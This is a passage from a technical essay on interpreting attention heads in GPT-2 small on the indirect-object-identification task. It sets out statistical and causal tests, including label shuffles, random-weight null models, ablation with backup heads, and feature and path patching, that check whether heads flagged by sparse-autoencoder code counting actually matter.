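A correct account of what a head writes can still leave out which tokens it attended to. A head's output is an average of values, weighted by attention, and different weights can give the same average. Suppose three earlier tokens have the values (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). A head that attends only to the third token outputs (1, 1). A head that attends equally to the first two also outputs (1, 1). The two outputs have the same code, although the heads attended to different tokens.

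Losing the attention pattern does no harm when screening for heads involved in a task, because two patterns that produce the same output have the same effect on the rest of the model. But the loss matters for claims about what operation a head performs, because the head's contribution may lie in its attention weights.

For example, the hard part of IOI is selecting the right name, and which name a name-mover head copies depends on its queries and keys. The head's output contains the name but not the reason it was copied. In the Elon sentence, a head that copies the name that occurs only once would write "Sam", and so would a head that always copies the name after "and". Both could have the same code on every prompt with this word order. Reversing the first two names would distinguish them, because only the first head would still be right.

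A changed code doesn't show which part of the head's calculation changed. A different query or key can redirect the head's attention, while a different value changes what it copies from the same position. O'Neill and Bui note that ACDC can treat a head's query, key and value as separate components, although its developers mostly worked with whole heads to save time. One could also train separate SAEs on queries, keys and values. If only the query codes differed between positive and negative prompts, the cause would probably be information arriving at the current token, such as the signal that S-inhibition heads send to the name-movers.

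Recording the attention weights would be simpler, since the model already calculates them in the run that produces the head outputs. The weights would show whether a flagged head attended to different tokens on the two kinds of prompt. But they can't replace the outputs. For example, head 5.5's attention weights wouldn't reveal its position signal in IOI.

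## Which tests would show that a flagged head matters?

Code counting could flag a head because of chance, the particular SAE, the wording of the prompts, or a signal that the model doesn't use. Different tests rule out different explanations. The quickest ones need no interventions and take minutes, so it makes sense to start with them.

### Shuffled labels

The experimenter keeps the codes from all 500 prompts, reassigns the labels "positive" and "negative" at random, and counts each head's positive-only codes again. Repeating this $B$ times shows what scores $T_b$ the head gets when the labels mean nothing. If its real score is $T_{\text{obs}}$, the p-value is:

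$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

If a head has 12 positive-only codes and 29 of 999 shuffles give at least 12, then $p$ = 30/1,000 = 0.03.

This test accounts for chance better than the earlier formula, which assumes that heads use their codes evenly. If a head scores high only because it has many rare codes, it will also score high when the labels are shuffled. The SAE needs no retraining because its training doesn't use the labels. If each negative prompt is a copy of a particular positive one, labels should switch only within pairs.

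With 144 heads, about seven would still pass a cutoff of 0.05 by chance. The simplest correction is to divide the cutoff by the number of heads, which gives about 0.00035. A p-value that low takes about 2,900 shuffles, but each shuffle only requires counting.

Passing shows that a head's codes are related to the kind of prompt, but a head that only responds to a new name will pass easily.

### New seeds and new prompts

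A head may also be flagged because of the SAE's random starting weights or the ten prompts used to train the SAE. O'Neill and Bui's whole procedure takes less than 15 seconds on GPT-2 small, so repeating it 20 times with new seeds and prompts takes about five minutes. How often each head is flagged across these runs is more useful than the average AUC.

The new prompts should change more than the names. One could move the repeated name, reword the sentence, or keep some repetition in the negative prompts. If a head is then no longer flagged, its codes probably signal repetition in general.

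### Networks with random weights

Even a stable result can come from a network that can't do the task. The 2009 brain-imaging study behind the title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) illustrates this. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional content. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

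A correction alone fixes the salmon result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* focuses more on effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than those in a randomised network. It proposes running the same analysis on "computational null models", such as copies of the network with random weights, and comparing the results with the p-value formula above.

The paper tries this on probes, with 100 randomised networks per experiment:

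- Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but at no layer could the test distinguish trained BERT from the randomised copies.
- Probes for parts of speech beat the randomised copies only in BERT's middle layers.
- Probes for the location of places explained about 45% of the variance using Pythia-160M's token embeddings alone, and about 38% after the embeddings had passed through random layers. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones.

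Comparing with a random network measures what training the layers added, so a tie doesn't mean that the information is absent. Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers.

For code counting, one would train a new SAE on each randomised copy of GPT-2 small and count codes as before. Keeping the trained embeddings would show how much of a head's score comes from the words alone. Twenty copies are enough to test one head chosen in advance, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or 0.048. Testing all 144 heads with the correction above would take about 2,900 copies, or roughly 12 hours at 15 seconds each. One would also have to rescale the head outputs. If they were much weaker in the random copies, the SAE might have almost no active features there, and the trained model would do better only because its outputs were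 larger.

### Four ways to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four failure modes. The examples from code counting are not in the paper.

| Failure | Meaning | Example in code counting |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, seed or settings, or ignores multiple comparisons | A head ranks highly with only one SAE seed |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly | A list of heads can't describe work done by MLPs |
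| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two different lists of heads each preserve performance |
| Estimand/claim mismatch | The quantity measured isn't the one in the claim | A changed output counts as proof of a computation |

Repeats and corrections address estimation error, and null models address much of the mismatch. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem and traces it to underspecification, where many explanations fit the same data, and overdetermination, where several pathways could each produce the behaviour. Permitting fewer or simpler explanations addresses the first, and more targeted interventions address the second. Code counting is vulnerable mainly to underspecification, because detectors, relays and ignored heads can all have the same codes. Ablation can settle some of these cases but is vulnerable to overdetermination.

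The paper also answers five alternative views:

- Some researchers would rather improve each method than add statistics. The paper replies that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines, are statistical remedies under other names.
- Realists hold that a network implements one particular algorithm. They still need evidence that singles it out.
- Others would choose the simplest explanation, but several can be equally simple.
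- A purely statistical approach would describe the network without causal claims. That leaves out claims such as "this head performs this step".
- Pragmatists judge explanations by their usefulness. A test of usefulness without a null model can still mislead.

The case for better methods has some merit here, because averaging over tokens discards position information that no null model can recover. The paper also exempts exploratory work, which generates hypotheses instead of testing them. Code counting fits that exemption only if the heads it lists are presented as candidates to investigate, not as the circuit.

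### Ablation and backup heads

The next step is to ablate or patch the flagged head and measure how the answer changes. A clear effect shows that the answer depends on the head. If there is no effect, the result is harder to interpret because other components may compensate.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this compensation in a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a player professionally plays, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They compared two quantities. The total effect is the change in the top answer's logit when later layers are free to respond. The direct effect is the change with everything else held fixed. For a head output $h$ at the final token that becomes $h'$, the direct effect on the logit difference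 in IOI would be:

$$\text{direct effect} = \frac{(h' - h)\cdot(w_{\text{right}} - w_{\text{wrong}})}{\sigma}$$

Here each $w$ is the direction that raises one name's logit, and $\sigma$ is the scale used in the final normalisation.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers and so add to the loss. In the middle layers, later changes restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer that contributed 1.0 would lower the logit by only about 0.3. Some of this recovery came from later attention layers, which contributed more after the ablation. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit and now lowered it less.

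Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole attention layers, not single heads. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads in several families of models on ordinary text and also found compensation. It was incomplete on average and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes more than making up for the effect lost. Part of it came from the final normalisation, which rescales what remains after the ablation.

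A small total effect is therefore weak evidence that a head doesn't matter. Reporting the direct effect as well helps with heads that affect the answer directly, such as the name-movers, but helps little with early heads, which act through later ones. For early heads, one can ablate the flagged head together with each of the other 143 heads and look for pairs whose joint effect is much larger than the sum of their separate effects. With 250 prompts, this takes about 36,000 runs.

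### How large should the effect be?

An effect needs a comparison, because replacing almost any head's output will change the answer a little. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed such comparisons for whole circuits. They applied three strict tests to six published circuits:

- Equivalence requires the circuit and the full model to outperform each other about equally often.
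- Independence requires that, with the circuit knocked out, the remaining model's scores are unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality requires every connection in the circuit to matter.

Two circuits compiled with Tracr passed all three tests. An induction circuit in a small model passed independence and minimality. The IOI and greater-than circuits failed all three tests. The IOI circuit outperformed the full model on only 24% of prompts, and the greater-than circuit on 7%. The docstring circuit failed equivalence and independence, and its minimality results are inconsistent. It passed according to the paper's main text, but according to an appendix, fewer than half its connections mattered more than random ones.

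For the minimality test, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new connections and measured the change in performance. Repeating this 10,000 times for IOI showed how much removing a presumably useless connection changes performance. They could then remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little loss of agreement with the full model.

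They also compared each circuit with 100 random ones, and at their settings a circuit had to beat at least 96 to pass. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed even when the random circuits were 90% as large as the full model. So a circuit can be far better than a random one and still contain unnecessary parts.

The same design would work for a list of flagged heads. One could add a random unflagged head to the list, remove it and record the change, then check whether removing each flagged head causes a larger change. This would help show which of the 29 heads flagged for greater-than have any effect.

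Even with good comparisons, a large effect from an intervention may partly reflect a clash between normal and corrupted activations. On IOI and greater-than, Shi and colleagues found that replacing all of the model's activations with ones from corrupted prompts did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. The pattern disappeared when they used zeros instead, which is a reason to try more than one kind of ablation.

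### Patching only the feature

A head may matter for a reason unrelated to its code, especially if it is polysemantic. To test the code itself, one can patch just the feature behind it. Kissane and colleagues write an activation as a sum of features plus a constant $b$ and the SAE's error term $\varepsilon$:

$$h = \sum_j f_j\, d_j + b + \varepsilon$$

Changing the strength of feature $i$ from its value on the positive prompt to its value on the negative one, and keeping everything else, gives:

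$$h' = h + \bigl(f_i(x^-) - f_i(x^+)\bigr)\, d_i$$

If the strength falls from 3.1 to 0.5, the experimenter subtracts 2.6 times the feature's direction from $h$. This keeps the error term, which is the part of $h$ that the SAE missed. Replacing $h$ with the SAE's reconstruction would remove that part too, and the resulting damage could look like an effect of the feature. Subtracting a random vector of the same length is a good control.

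O'Neill and Bui's codes describe an average over tokens, which complicates testing. Only the last five of the 13 tokens in the Elon prompts can differ, so shifting the average by a given vector means adding 13/5 = 2.6 times that vector at each of those five.

Patching a single direction can mislead in a way that patching a whole component doesn't. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that copies its input $x$. Its hidden layer is $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number isn't connected to the output, and the second is always 0, so only the third carries $x$ to the output.

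Suppose the input is 1 and the experimenter patches in the value from an input of 5, but only along the direction halfway between the first two numbers. The hidden layer changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the output for an input of 5, although the network never uses that direction to carry its input. The first number differs between the two inputs, and the patch moved part of that difference into the second number, which can affect the output but normally doesn't.

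The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used an optimisation method to search the layer 8 MLP, which plays no significant part in Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, for a direction that carries the position of the names. Patching the direction they found lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the MLP's whole hidden layer raised it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. A direction found in the residual stream, where the signal should be, lowered the logit difference by 140.7% and passed further checks.

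Researchers dispute whether to call this an illusion. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between the misleading and genuine directions is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden layer turns one into the other. They argue that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix separate components. In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and they attributed the practical examples to how the directions were trained and evaluated.

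Either way, if one direction has a much larger effect than the whole component, the discrepancy needs explaining. SAE features should be less prone to this problem than optimised directions, because SAE training doesn't reward changing the model's answer. A head also has less room for disconnected directions than the MLP. The MLP's hidden layer has 3,072 dimensions and writes to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output, whereas a head maps 64 dimensions to 768.

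### Patching the path to the reader

Path patching tests the more specific claim that a particular later component uses the head's output. It takes few runs for one head, but someone has to propose which component to test first.

For early heads, it helps to measure the behaviour of the heads that read their output, as well as the final answer. For example, if a name-mover head's attention shifts when its input from an S-inhibition head changes, that shift can still be measured even if backup heads in later layers restore the answer.

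### Several circuits for one behaviour

A head can pass all of these tests even when its circuit is not the only one that explains the behaviour. In a minimal example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, an input $X$ is 0 or 1, components A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Either component alone reproduces the output when the other is set to zero. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them, because they are interchangeable.

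More interventions do help in this case. If the experimenter sets A to 1 when $X$ is 0, the model outputs 1, while the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 likewise rules out the circuit with only A. Only the circuit with both components predicts every result correctly.

Real networks may have many sets of heads that explain a task equally well. Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched toy models exhaustively and reported many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, including in random networks. Many of the circuits were both faithful to the model and minimal. It is unclear how far this applies to large language models, which nobody can search exhaustively. But if two lists of heads work equally well, a researcher should report both.

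### A protocol for head 2.2

Head 2.2 is a good test case because code counting flags it and Wang et al. assign it a specific role, copying the first "Elon" to "and" for the induction heads. The cutoffs below are suggestions.

| Test | Procedure | Result that would count against the head |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Recount after 9,999 shuffles | Three or more shuffles match its real score |
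| New seeds and prompts | Repeat the procedure 20 times | The method often fails to flag it |
| Random weights | Count codes in 20 copies with random layers and trained embeddings | Head 2.2 scores as high in any copy |
| Patching the head | Use outputs from the negative prompts, then from prompts with three new names | The logit difference changes no more than for other heads in layer 2 |
| Patching the feature | Shift the flagged feature at the last five tokens | A random direction has as much effect |
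| Patching the path | Change its output at "and" only in the keys of heads 5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9 | Their attention from the second "Elon" to "and" stays the same |

Head 2.2 will probably get mixed results. It should pass the label shuffle, because the name it copies to "gave" differs between the two kinds of prompt. It might fail the comparison with random networks if a changed name is enough to change the codes.

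Patching from the negative prompts should have little effect, because the head's output at "and" is identical on both kinds of prompt. Patching from prompts with three new names changes that output and should have a larger effect, although head 4.11 has the same function and may hide some of it. Patching both heads together would test this. Patching the path from the head to the induction heads should also have an effect, since Wang and colleagues found the head that way.

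If the results come out this way, head 2.2 matters for IOI, but its code reflects what it copies to "gave", not the step at "and" that the circuit depends on. Only the last three tests would distinguish head 2.2 from a head outside the circuit that copies names in the same way.
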